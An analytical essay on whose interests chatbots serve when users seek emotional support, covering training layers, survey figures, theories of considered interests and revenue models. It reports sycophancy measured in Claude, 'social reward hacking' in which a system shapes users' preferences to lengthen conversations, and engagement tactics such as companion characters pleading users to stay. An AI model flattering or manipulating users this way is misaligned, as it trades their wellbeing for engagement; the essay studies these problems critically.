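# Whose Interests Chatbots Serve When They Offer Support

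## What support behaviour is and who has a stake in it

Chatbots are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Companies sell most of them as tools for work, study and search, and some as artificial friends or partners. People bring grief, worry and loneliness to both kinds. Support behaviour is what a chatbot does when a person seeks comfort, encouragement, company or personal advice from it. The term covers the wording of the reply, any referral to other people or services, and how the conversation ends. Companies decide much of this behaviour, and many earn money from the same conversations.

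Suppose a user writes at one in the morning that her partner has moved out, that she cannot stop crying, and that she wants the chatbot to stay with her for a while. The chatbot could console her and ask what happened, which may lead to an hour of talk. That suits a company that counts messages, and it may suit her too, if she needs companionship at that hour. Offering a few kind words and asking which friend she could ring tomorrow would suit her friends, and probably the user herself a month later. Telling her that she always deserved better would please her now but be unfair to her partner, who is not there to give his side. Giving her a crisis-line number and little else would protect the company from blame. Recommending a paid meditation course would suit whoever sells it.

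Real replies mix these motives. In one sample conversation from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The approved reply thanks the user, adds that "you deserve connection with others too", and closes by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. That question may help the user think, but it also invites another message, and the wording alone doesn't show which purpose it serves.

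### General assistants and companion apps

A general assistant is a chatbot that a company sells for many purposes, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Meta AI. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, mainly offers a relationship with an artificial character. Findings about one kind may not apply to the other, as Anthropic warned in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025).

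However, emotional use also occurs on general-purpose chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a poll from Elon University in North Carolina, classed 27% of American adult internet users as "companion users". Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as example systems. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, while about a tenth or fewer use Character.AI. A regulator who examined only companion apps would probably miss most of the emotional use.

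### The layers that set a reply

The first layer is pre-training, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes as learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model at this stage has no settled manner of its own and can continue a consoling letter or a cruel one.

Training on feedback comes next. The company shows the model examples of good answers. The model then writes replies, a second model grades them, and the company adjusts the first model towards the replies with high grades. The second model often learns to grade from people's choices between pairs of replies. This stage produces much of a chatbot's warmth, but it can also produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests justify. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated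 classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations where the user did not push back against Claude and 18% of those where the user did. Anthropic's explanation is that it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and that pushback combined with a one-sided story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

The third layer is the company's behaviour specification, its written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Companies apply these documents largely through training. To improve relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of many invented scenarios and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the constitution. OpenAI writes more detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies in sensitive conversations, and uses them to teach and score the model.

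The deployer's instructions come fourth. The deployer is the business that puts the model in front of users, and it may have trained the model itself or may rent it from another company. It writes a system prompt, which is sent to the model with every user message and which users usually do not see. The same model can act as a brisk helper for bank customers under one business's prompt and as a devoted boyfriend under another's.

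Product features form the last layer, and they work partly outside the conversation:

- **Memory.** ChatGPT's default model draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users can delete memories or open a temporary chat.
- **Routing and safety context.** OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. It has also tested "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from earlier messages into later ones; OpenAI limits this work to self-harm and harm to others.
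- **Reminders and messages.** ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. In the other direction, OpenAI now lets its personal agents send and receive text messages, so contact no longer depends on the user opening the app.

Tone can also vary with the subject. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that some users want neutral replies and others want empathy, and that an assistant should offer, for example, more warmth on health or relationships. An auditor who tests the model without the deployer's instructions and product features may therefore be testing something that no user uses.

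### The parties and their stakes

The user has the most at stake. A Washington Post story carried by Newsday reported that, in the Elon poll, half of the companion users said talking to AI makes them feel better when stressed or upset. Nearly 60% found chatbots very or moderately helpful with personal decisions. More than a third said chatbots agreed with them too much, and 15% said chatbots made them feel less in touch with reality. Nearly four in ten had told AI things they would not tell other people. The company then holds those secrets, which police can request and which can be used in court.

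These conversations bring the model developer subscriptions, loyalty and often training data for its next model. They also bring lawsuits from families of people who developed delusions or harmed themselves or others after long chats. The families allege that companies including OpenAI and Google designed their products to be compelling without proper regard for safety. Both companies deny responsibility. A deployer that rents its model from a developer shares the revenue and the reputational risk, but has less control over how the model behaves in difficult conversations.

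Investors want growth, and they commonly look for it in engagement (measured use, such as messages sent or minutes spent) and retention (the share of users who return after a set time). Advertisers want attention and some knowledge of people's needs. When OpenAI released figures showing that consumer ChatGPT use was shifting from work towards personal tasks, Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) noted that the shift could help the company's young advertising business. Brands also take a risk if their ads appear beside a conversation about someone's crisis.

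People close to the user rarely see the conversation, though it may be about them. Anthropic found cases where Claude agreed outright that a partner or relative was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The user may spend time with the chatbot and confide in it instead of them, or may become calmer around them. Some companies now give these people a small formal role. OpenAI sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use, and said in February 2026 that it was preparing a way to notify others when a user may need support.

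Society has a stake in chatbot support because it may affect public health and how people keep one another company. Chatbots may reach people whom clinics do not, or they may draw people away from help. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) summarises a June 2026 Pew survey of Americans in which 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said they do more to help. The survey is evidence of what the public fears, but it offers little evidence of what happens to users.

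### Following the company and failing the user

A model that does exactly what its company wants can still fail the person using it, most simply when the company wants the wrong thing. If a company instructs its companion app's character to plead with users to stay whenever they say goodnight, a character that pleads is working as the company intended.

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) propose treating chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the organisation that deploys them. Good salespeople listen, show empathy and adapt to customers, which makes customers feel understood and lowers their resistance. Chatbots reproduce those cues through fluent language, politeness and apparent attention. Users then trust a chatbot because it is fluent, responsive and easy to use, although none of these qualities is evidence of whose goals it pursues.

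The comparison is useful but overstated. Gulati and Oliver write that the objectives are "rarely aligned" with users' wellbeing, but they do not measure the gap, and they call for research to quantify it. Companies sometimes train against traits that would sell. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, although it cannot say how much of the fall came from the new training data. Sellers who depend on repeat custom also have some reason to look after their customers. A narrower claim holds up better, which is that users cannot infer the seller's purpose from a caring manner. In one respect chatbot users are worse placed than shoppers, who at least know that the person behind the counter is there to sell.

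Good intentions do not guarantee good support, because a company has to turn them into something it can score. OpenAI's automated tests rated an updated GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the company's own definition of "desired behavior" in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI across its mental health categories agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so they differed over whether a reply was acceptable in roughly a quarter of judgements.

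A rule that suits most users can fail a particular user. Referring people to a professional is a sensible default, but Anthropic found that people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford one. Whether the default serves them depends on their considered interests, meaning what they would want for themselves if they had relevant information and time to reflect.

### How common emotional use is

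The most serious cases make up a small share of users but involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society gave these shares as 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which it uses as an indicator of emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for emotional needs at the expense of other people, duties or wellbeing.

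OpenAI's detection system produced these estimates by flagging conversations, and rare conditions are hard to count that way. If 15 users in every 10,000 really were that attached, a detector that caught them all but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 25 people, ten of them by mistake. Missed cases lower the count. The three groups also overlap, so their shares can't be added together, and a weekly share doesn't measure how many people are ever affected. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than a billion. If all of them were active weekly and the 2025 rate still held, 0.15% would be at least 1.5 million people, but OpenAI cautioned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

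Ordinary emotional use is far more common. Besides the studies above, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study of adults who use generative AI, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of young people.

| Source | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.9% of ChatGPT messages | Messages about relationships and personal reflection. Software sorted one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, May 2024 to June 2025. The sample leaves out minors, business accounts, logged-out users and people who opted out of training. |
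| Newsday, citing OpenAI data for June 2026 | 9% of ChatGPT messages | "Self-expression", which includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection. The share has more than doubled since August 2024. |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2.9% of Claude conversations | Advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay with an emotional motive. Software sorted about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts. |
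| Anthropic, 2026 | About 6% of Claude conversations | Questions about what the user should do in their own life. Software sorted about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, after a filter for unique users. |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 10% of US adults | People who say they use chatbots for emotional support, among 5,119 adults in February 2026. |
| Rainie and Husser | 27% of US adult internet users | People who passed screening questions on how often they use AI and on emotional or social use, among 4,031 adults in May 2026. |
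| Gawel | Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI | People who use it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. |
| Gault | 33% of people aged 15 to 22 | People who say they have used AI as a companion, among more than 16,000 in 16 countries. |

The low figures and the high ones can both be right, because company logs count messages and surveys count people. If someone sends forty-nine messages about recipes and spreadsheets and one about a divorce, only 2% of their messages are emotional, but a survey would count them as a person who uses chatbots for support. Anthropic's 2.9% and 6% don't show a trend, because the later count includes careers and money and excludes people who only want company. OpenAI's 9% for "self-expression" in 2026 describes the topic of messages, while the 11% that Chatterji and colleagues put under "expressing" describes intent,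 meaning that the user voices views or feelings without asking for anything. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) keeps the intent measure up to date. The doubling since August 2024 is based on the same measure at both dates, and it is the best sign in these figures that emotional use of ChatGPT has grown.

Each method has its own bias. Surveys depend on respondents' memory and honesty. The log studies come from companies with an interest in the answer, and they cover only general assistants. Averages also don't show who the users are. According to Gawel, almost half of the adults in severe psychological distress who use generative AI turn to it for help. The young people in the Gallup survey who use AI as a companion report more loneliness than others, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness leads to this use or results from it.

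To judge whose interests a chatbot serves, an assessor can start by defining the user's considered interests. The assessor can then examine how the company makes money, trace how business measures enter training and product tests, and find out who writes the rules for support. The next steps are to test the chatbot's behaviour, measure whether users end up better off, weigh possible changes, and finally check what the law can enforce.

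## Defining the user's considered interests

An assessor who finds that a chatbot failed its user must be able to say what it should have served instead. "What the user wants" is too vague a standard, because a person's words, ratings, habits and second thoughts often point to different replies. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six goals that an AI system might pursue on a person's behalf: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values.

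Support behaviour calls for a slightly different list. Chatbots now usually interpret requests as intended, so instructions and intentions can share one entry. Momentary approval needs its own entry because companies collect ratings and train on them. Gabriel's "interests" are better split in two, since what people would want for themselves after reflection may differ from what an outsider thinks is good for them. Moral values mostly concern other people, so they work better as a limit on all six entries than as an entry of their own.

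### Six things a reply could serve

Suppose the woman whose partner has moved out asks the chatbot to write a message that will win him back tonight, and says it must not tell her to sleep or call anyone. Her last two late-night messages to him led to arguments. She has chatted with the chatbot until three in the morning four nights in a row. On a calmer day, she told it that she isn't sure the relationship was good for her and that she misses her sister.

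| Standard | What it means | The reply it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | What her words ask for | Write the message and add nothing. |
| Momentary approval | What she would rate highest now | Praise the message and tell her he would be a fool to refuse. |
| Revealed preference | What her past behaviour appears to show she wants | Offer another draft and ask another question about him, since such replies have kept her talking longest. |
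| Informed preference | What she would want now if she had the facts and reasoned well | Help with the message, remind her of the two rows, and suggest sending it in the morning. |
| Considered interests | What she would want for herself with relevant information and time to reflect | Keep her company for a while, put the message aside, and help her think about whether she wants him back and how to reach her sister. |
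| Welfare judged from outside | What someone else thinks is good for her | Tell her to sleep and refer her to a counsellor, although she has tried counselling and doesn't want more. |

Following instructions is often right, but it can harm the person who gives them. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Approval can mislead because it is only a proxy for the goal. In the computer game CoastRunners, an artificial agent trained to get a high score went round in circles and never finished the race. A chatbot trained to get high ratings could likewise learn to please people without helping them with their problems.

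Revealed preference is attractive because it draws on data that companies already hold and gives weight to what people do over what others think they should do. Gabriel raises three objections to it. People sometimes choose what harms them, through ignorance, addiction or a steep preference for the present. They also have preferences about how others behave, some of them malicious. And preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone with few opportunities may come to want little. This third objection is important for companionship, because a person who has been lonely for years may choose the chatbot every evening after giving up on anyone else calling. Inferring goals from behaviour is also technically difficult, since many different sets of goals fit the same actions. The woman's four late nights are consistent with enjoying the talk, dreading sleep or finding it hard to stop.

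Informed preference corrects errors of fact and reasoning but doesn't change a person's goals. Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume for the view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harm. The woman could know every relevant fact and still want, at one in the morning, to win him back whatever it takes. Her considered interests are what she would want for herself after time to reflect, rather than what she wants now.

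A standard of welfare judged from outside handles self-harm better. Gabriel lists goods such as health, security, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and argues that people disagree fairly little about them. That makes outside welfare useful as a minimum standard, but as a general one it leaves out too much about the individual, as the unwanted referral shows. Having an interest in something also doesn't entitle a person to it. Reading her former partner's private messages might give the woman peace of mind, but the chatbot still shouldn't help her do it.

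### How a more compelling product can leave users worse off

Revealed preference fails predictably when people are in conflict with themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to think the guest wanted more. Their model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only what they do, so the problem would arise even without a profit motive.

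Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberating self, and goes through a series of items. In a chat, an item could be one exchange. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange to the deliberating self, for as long as that self still has a reason to be there.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each exchange, that the deliberating self still has a reason to continue.
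- *p* is the chance that an exchange hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the deliberating self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) exchanges on average, and each of these yields *v* − *W*. The user would now like to leave but carries on for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) exchanges on average, and each one costs *W*, because the time goes and nothing comes back. Adding the phases together gives:

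Average use = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberating self foresees this and the user stays away altogether.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exchange with the chatbot is worth 2 points to the user, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and *q* is 0.9. The user then wants ten exchanges, for a net gain of 10 points. The company tries a series of changes that raise *p* and affect nothing else, such as ending every reply with a question.

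| *p* | Average exchanges | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (a visit would cost the user 1.5 points, so the user quits) |

An analyst who looked only at the middle column would approve every increase in *p* up to 0.9 and would not understand why the user then left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the level that produces the most use leaves the user with no net benefit. With these numbers, that level is about 0.91, at which the user has 20 exchanges.

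Longer use can also mean that the user benefits more. Suppose the company keeps *p* at 0.5 and makes its conversations richer, so that the user has reason to stay for 13 exchanges instead of 10. Average use is then 14 exchanges, the same as when *p* was 0.8, but the net benefit is 12 points instead of 6. The company cannot distinguish these cases by session length.

A rise in *p* isn't always bad for the user. Warmth may make a chatbot both harder to leave and more worth talking to. If the value of an exchange were 2 + 0.4*p*, the net benefit would rise from 10 points at a *p* of zero to a peak of 11 at 0.5, then fall to 9.2 at 0.8. So an assessor can't condemn a feature merely because it keeps people talking. Sessions can also lengthen because the user needs more time to get the same thing done, as when a chatbot spreads one piece of advice over ten messages.

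The model was made for feeds of posts and videos and fits chatbots imperfectly. It treats items as independent, whereas each chatbot reply builds on the last. It also assumes that users judge correctly how a visit will affect them. People who misjudge this might keep using a product that leaves them worse off, and the company would never see them suddenly leave, which would have warned it of the problem. Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues simply count the deliberating self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is disputed.

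### Whether there is a true preference to find

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives one of the main defences of that step. Railton imagines a version of a person, A, who has full knowledge of themselves and their situation, a perfect imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He calls this version A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek in A's actual circumstances, or roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were ...". Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

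This account is less paternalistic than it may sound, because the adviser has to consider A's existing tastes and how unpleasant A would find the alternative. Railton also accepts that some people's good may include things that others find repulsive.

Railton also acknowledges that giving someone all that information could disturb the very wishes it was meant to reveal, and that even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to change them. The adviser might find several courses equally good, which Railton regards as harmless. He takes more seriously the worry that A+ may have no definite wishes at all. One of his answers assumes that the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end, an assumption he calls a big "if". The woman in the example might end up wanting one thing if she heard first how miserable her former partner was and then how often he had lied,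 and another if she heard these in the reverse order.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to do without idealised selves in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Roughly, their criterion is that option x beats option y if people never choose y when x is available. Bernheim has described the approach as defining welfare directly by choice, without reference to wellbeing or underlying objectives. Applying the criterion never means overruling anyone, but it often gives no answer where an assessor most needs one. If the woman sets the app to close at midnight but then chooses at midnight to keep talking, she has chosen each option over the other, so neither beats the other. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion doesn't settle every case, and they leave room for principled refinements. For instance, one might discount choices a user made while misinformed, but someone would have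 to decide which choices those are.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a more fundamental objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. When people choose inconsistently, they argue, behavioural economists tend to treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. This approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but nobody has explained the psychology of that inner agent. In one experiment they discuss, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Nothing in the experiment shows which price is the mistake, even though the gap looks irrational. By the same argument, if the woman wanted an early night in the afternoon but wants company at one in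 the morning, the later wish is no less her own.

Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are clear mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake by any reasonable account. Some users seeking support make similarly clear mistakes, such as thinking that a companion character is a licensed therapist or that nobody else can ever read the conversation. An assessor can be most confident in these cases, because identifying the error doesn't require a theory of the inner self.

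*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends reconstructed preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together and doesn't require a hidden reasoner. The woman wants to be rested and to see more of her sister, but she talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m., and she can notice for herself that these don't fit. This seems right, but coherence doesn't determine which of the three she should change.

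*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as the target of alignment at all. It accepts that informed preferences help when people only lack facts. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice or a new way of life, and the later ones are then no better informed than the earlier ones. Other preferences depend on relationships, as a parent's do, and some choices are between options so different that neither is better overall.

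Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know the answer. It gives weight to values that may matter more to the person than the immediate request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. An assessor can check much of this from a transcript, which is a considerable advantage over guessing what an ideal adviser would want. The proposal is harder to apply to companion apps, because it isn't obvious what role an artificial boyfriend has and whether it should meet the standards of a partner, a friend or an entertainer. They also think society has to settle the standards collectively, so a company that writes them alone has met only part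 of the proposal.

The critics' main lesson for an assessor is to treat a claim about someone's considered interests as a hypothesis. The person's own words and choices can support or contradict it, and sometimes they leave it open.

### When the relationship changes what the user wants

Even a well-supported hypothesis can go out of date, because talking to the chatbot may change the person. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a sustained relationship with an AI system affects both what people want and how they judge the system's replies. This makes alignment what they call a "non-stationary target". Their term "socioaffective alignment" means fitting a system to a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other.

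They expect people to feel that they are in a relationship when each side affects the other, neither seems replaceable, and past conversations carry over into later ones. They noted that most chatbots at the time started afresh in each session. Memory features like ChatGPT's now supply much of the missing continuity.

The danger they describe is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring longer conversations, more disclosure or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. Imagine a user who at first rates flattering replies four out of five and frank ones three. After six months of flattery, she gives flattering replies a five and frank ones a one. The company's figures show a happier user who clearly prefers flattery, but the chatbot may have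 created that preference.

Kirk and colleagues describe three resulting dilemmas, each tied to a basic psychological need. The first, tied to competence, is whether to please the user's present self or challenge it for the benefit of their future self. The second, tied to autonomy, is how far a choice is still the user's own when the system has helped shape it. The third, tied to relatedness, or the need to belong, is how to weigh the comfort of an AI companion against the risk of withdrawing from other people. In the woman's case, all three arise in one night: whether to question her plan, whether the plan came from her or from four nights of leading questions, and whether the chatbot is taking her sister's place.

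A change in what a user wants is not necessarily bad, since friends, teachers and therapists also cause such changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. Kirk and colleagues' argument is also mostly conceptual. They observe that much of the research on how people respond to computers rests on single sessions, and call for studies of real relationships over time. An assessor who suspects this kind of influence therefore needs evidence about the particular product, gathered by asking users what they want early on and again later, and examining what caused any change.

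### The charge of paternalism

If a company may serve what users would want on reflection, it can attribute its own opinions to them. It could have its chatbot discourage divorce, or refuse to talk frankly about sex, and call this respect for users' considered interests. It could also decide that thoughtful users would want to keep their subscriptions. Users would find such claims hard to disprove, because nobody can check what an ideal adviser would say. The risk is practical, since OpenAI already appeals to what users would endorse on reflection. Thoma (2020), writing about Sugden's work, counts humility about other people's interests among the liberal credentials of the traditional approach in economics. A company that second-guesses its users' choices gives up some of that humility.

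Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, usually reply that influence is unavoidable. In their standard case, which Infante and colleagues discuss, a cafeteria's customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put the food somewhere. Similarly, a company has to give its chatbot some tone and some way of ending a conversation. The company will therefore influence users, but that doesn't make it a good judge of what they want. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", but Infante and colleagues answer that the planner still has to reconstruct those judgements.

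A better reply is that judging a product is different from overriding its user. Infante and colleagues separate the question of how to measure welfare from the question of what governments should do about it. An auditor can find that a chatbot's parting questions keep people up against their own wishes, and recommend a setting that lets users turn the questions off, without overruling anyone. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this would lower *p* and return decisions to the deliberating self. A critic can object that this favours one self over the other, and some users do sincerely want to stay up late chatting, but those users can leave the questions on.

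The abuse also becomes harder if the company has the burden of proof. A company that claims to act on its users' considered interests should be able to cite what users have said or done, and should give way when they disagree. If a calm, well-informed user repeatedly chooses the long conversations, the company's claim about that user is wrong. Sometimes the company should refuse a request anyway, because someone's life is at risk or the request would harm another person. It should then say openly that it is applying an outside standard, rather than pretend that the user really wants the refusal.

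These replies support using considered interests as a standard that outsiders can check against evidence from the users themselves, but not as a private judgement that a company makes about its users.

### Four tests and where they fail

The evidence has to come from substitutes for the ideal adviser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that decisions people make after longer deliberation are better evidence of what they value. The four tests below have different weaknesses, so agreement between two of them is more convincing than a strong result on one.

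To measure later regret, the assessor asks users the next day, or a month later, whether they are glad they spent the time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how long people wanted to stay with how long they did stay. In the worked example, the gap is four exchanges when *p* is 0.8. They also suggest checking whether satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, which would point to a product that is valuable but hard to leave.

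Regret is a poor target, however. People who never open the app have no regrets about using it, and in the example where warmth adds value, the user gains most when one exchange in 11 is unwanted. Some people regret using a chatbot only because they are embarrassed to have needed one, while others regret nothing because using it has changed them so much. People's judgements of their own lives also depend on what they happen to be thinking about when asked.

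**Goals stated in advance.** Before they begin, or in a calm moment, users say what they want from the chatbot and what would count as a bad sign, and the assessor later compares this with what happened. Users make these statements before momentary impulses can influence them and, if the assessor collects the statements early enough, before the relationship with the chatbot has had much effect. Behaviour can also be evidence of what users want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if more users switch on break reminders while a company is optimising for engagement, the extra use is probably unwanted.

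But the goals people state depend partly on their circumstances at the time. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. Early goals can also be too narrow. Someone who signed up for help with job applications and instead found comfort after a death hasn't been harmed by the change of plan.

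**Endorsement once the mechanism is disclosed.** The assessor tells users how a behaviour works and asks whether they still want it. Kirk and colleagues want systems that help people recognise dynamics they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". Suppose a companion character sounds hurt whenever the user says goodnight. The assessor could explain that the company wrote this into the character's instructions because it lengthens sessions. If most users want it gone after hearing this, the behaviour was probably working only because they didn't know why it was there.

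The test detects influence that depends on concealment, but it can miss harm that users accept knowingly, as smokers do. The wording of the explanation can also change the result. Often the company can't say which part of training produced a behaviour, so it has no clear mechanism to disclose. Railton's worry about disturbance applies here too, because someone who learns that a chatbot's kindness came from thousands of graded replies may stop finding it comforting, even if the comfort was doing them good.

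**What people choose for someone they care about.** The assessor shows users a conversation like their own and asks how they would want the chatbot to answer a sister or a close friend. Choosing for someone else reduces the influence of the user's own cravings and pride, and the question is close to the one Railton puts to his adviser.

Asking people what reply they would want a friend to receive has a weakness, because people can be paternalistic towards those they love. Infante and colleagues mention the parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's diet, but the child's wish for chocolate is real and isn't a mistake. People also know less about a friend's worst nights than the friend does, and may recommend the support that sounds most respectable. The assessor can follow up by asking whether they would accept the same reply themselves. If they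 say no, they may be influenced by the late-night pull, or they may know something about their own needs that they couldn't know about the friend's, and the answer alone won't show which.

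## Examining how the company earns money from the chatbot

After an assessor has judged what users would want on reflection, the next step is to find out which replies make the company money. This shows what kind of behavior commercial pressure favors, though it doesn't determine how the chatbot behaves, since people inside a company can resist that pressure. For each source of income, an assessor can ask whether one more message earns or costs the company money, and which users matter most to profit.

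### What one more message is worth

Under a flat subscription, each additional message costs the company money because the reply uses computing power and the fee stays the same. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing power at more than $9 billion. The most profitable subscribers pay every month and write little, like gym members who rarely go. However, the company's decisions mostly concern subscribers who might cancel and free users who might start paying.

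Advertising can make the same message profitable. The most valuable users are then frequent visitors whom advertisers want to reach, especially people about to buy something. Longer conversations bring in more money if advertisers pay each time an ad appears, but if they pay for clicks or sales, a message earns money only when it leads towards a purchase. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns in ChatGPT now use click pricing or bidding for outcomes. Hours of talk are therefore worth less to OpenAI than they would be to a television channel, while talk about things to buy is worth more.

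Companion apps often combine a subscription with in-app purchases, such as voice calls, pictures or gifts for the character. Messages covered by the subscription cost the company money, but they also lead up to the next purchase. An app that sells message credits earns money from each message. In mobile games, a small group of players often accounts for most of the spending. If a companion app follows this pattern, its profit depends on its most attached users, some of whom may be close to relying on it emotionally. An auditor should ask what share of income comes from the top 1% of spenders and how many hours a day those users spend in the app.

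Developers that rent out their models usually charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so each extra message earns the developer money and costs the deployer money. The developer's most important customers are large business accounts. What the deployer wants from users depends on its own pricing. Pressure to cut costs can fail users, just as pressure to keep them talking can. For example, an employer that pays per message for a staff support line has a reason to refer people elsewhere quickly, even when someone needs to talk for an hour.

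Investors pay for expected growth, so new and returning users matter most. A message that loses money today may still be worth sending if it adds to the count of active users. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) described growing pressure on OpenAI to justify an $852 billion valuation before an expected public offering. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that the quarter was nearly 20% below internal projections. So an assessor can't assume that a company wants fewer messages just because it loses money on them.

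### When longer conversations start to pay

A simple calculation compares a subscriber with a user who sees ads. All the numbers are invented:

- The subscriber pays $20 a month and sees no ads.
- The other user pays nothing and sees an ad under one reply in ten.
- Each message costs the company 1 cent to answer.
- An ad earns 8 cents on average in a weak market and 15 cents in a strong one, which comes to 0.8 or 1.5 cents per message.

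If *n* is the number of messages in a month and *a* is the advertising income per message in dollars, then:

Monthly profit from the subscriber = 20 − 0.01*n*

Monthly profit from the user who sees ads = (*a* − 0.01)*n*

| Messages a month | $20 flat fee | Ads, weak market | Ads, strong market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $19.00 | −$0.20 | $0.50 |
| 500 | $15.00 | −$1.00 | $2.50 |
| 1,000 | $10.00 | −$2.00 | $5.00 |
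| 2,000 | $0.00 | −$4.00 | $10.00 |
| 3,000 | −$10.00 | −$6.00 | $15.00 |

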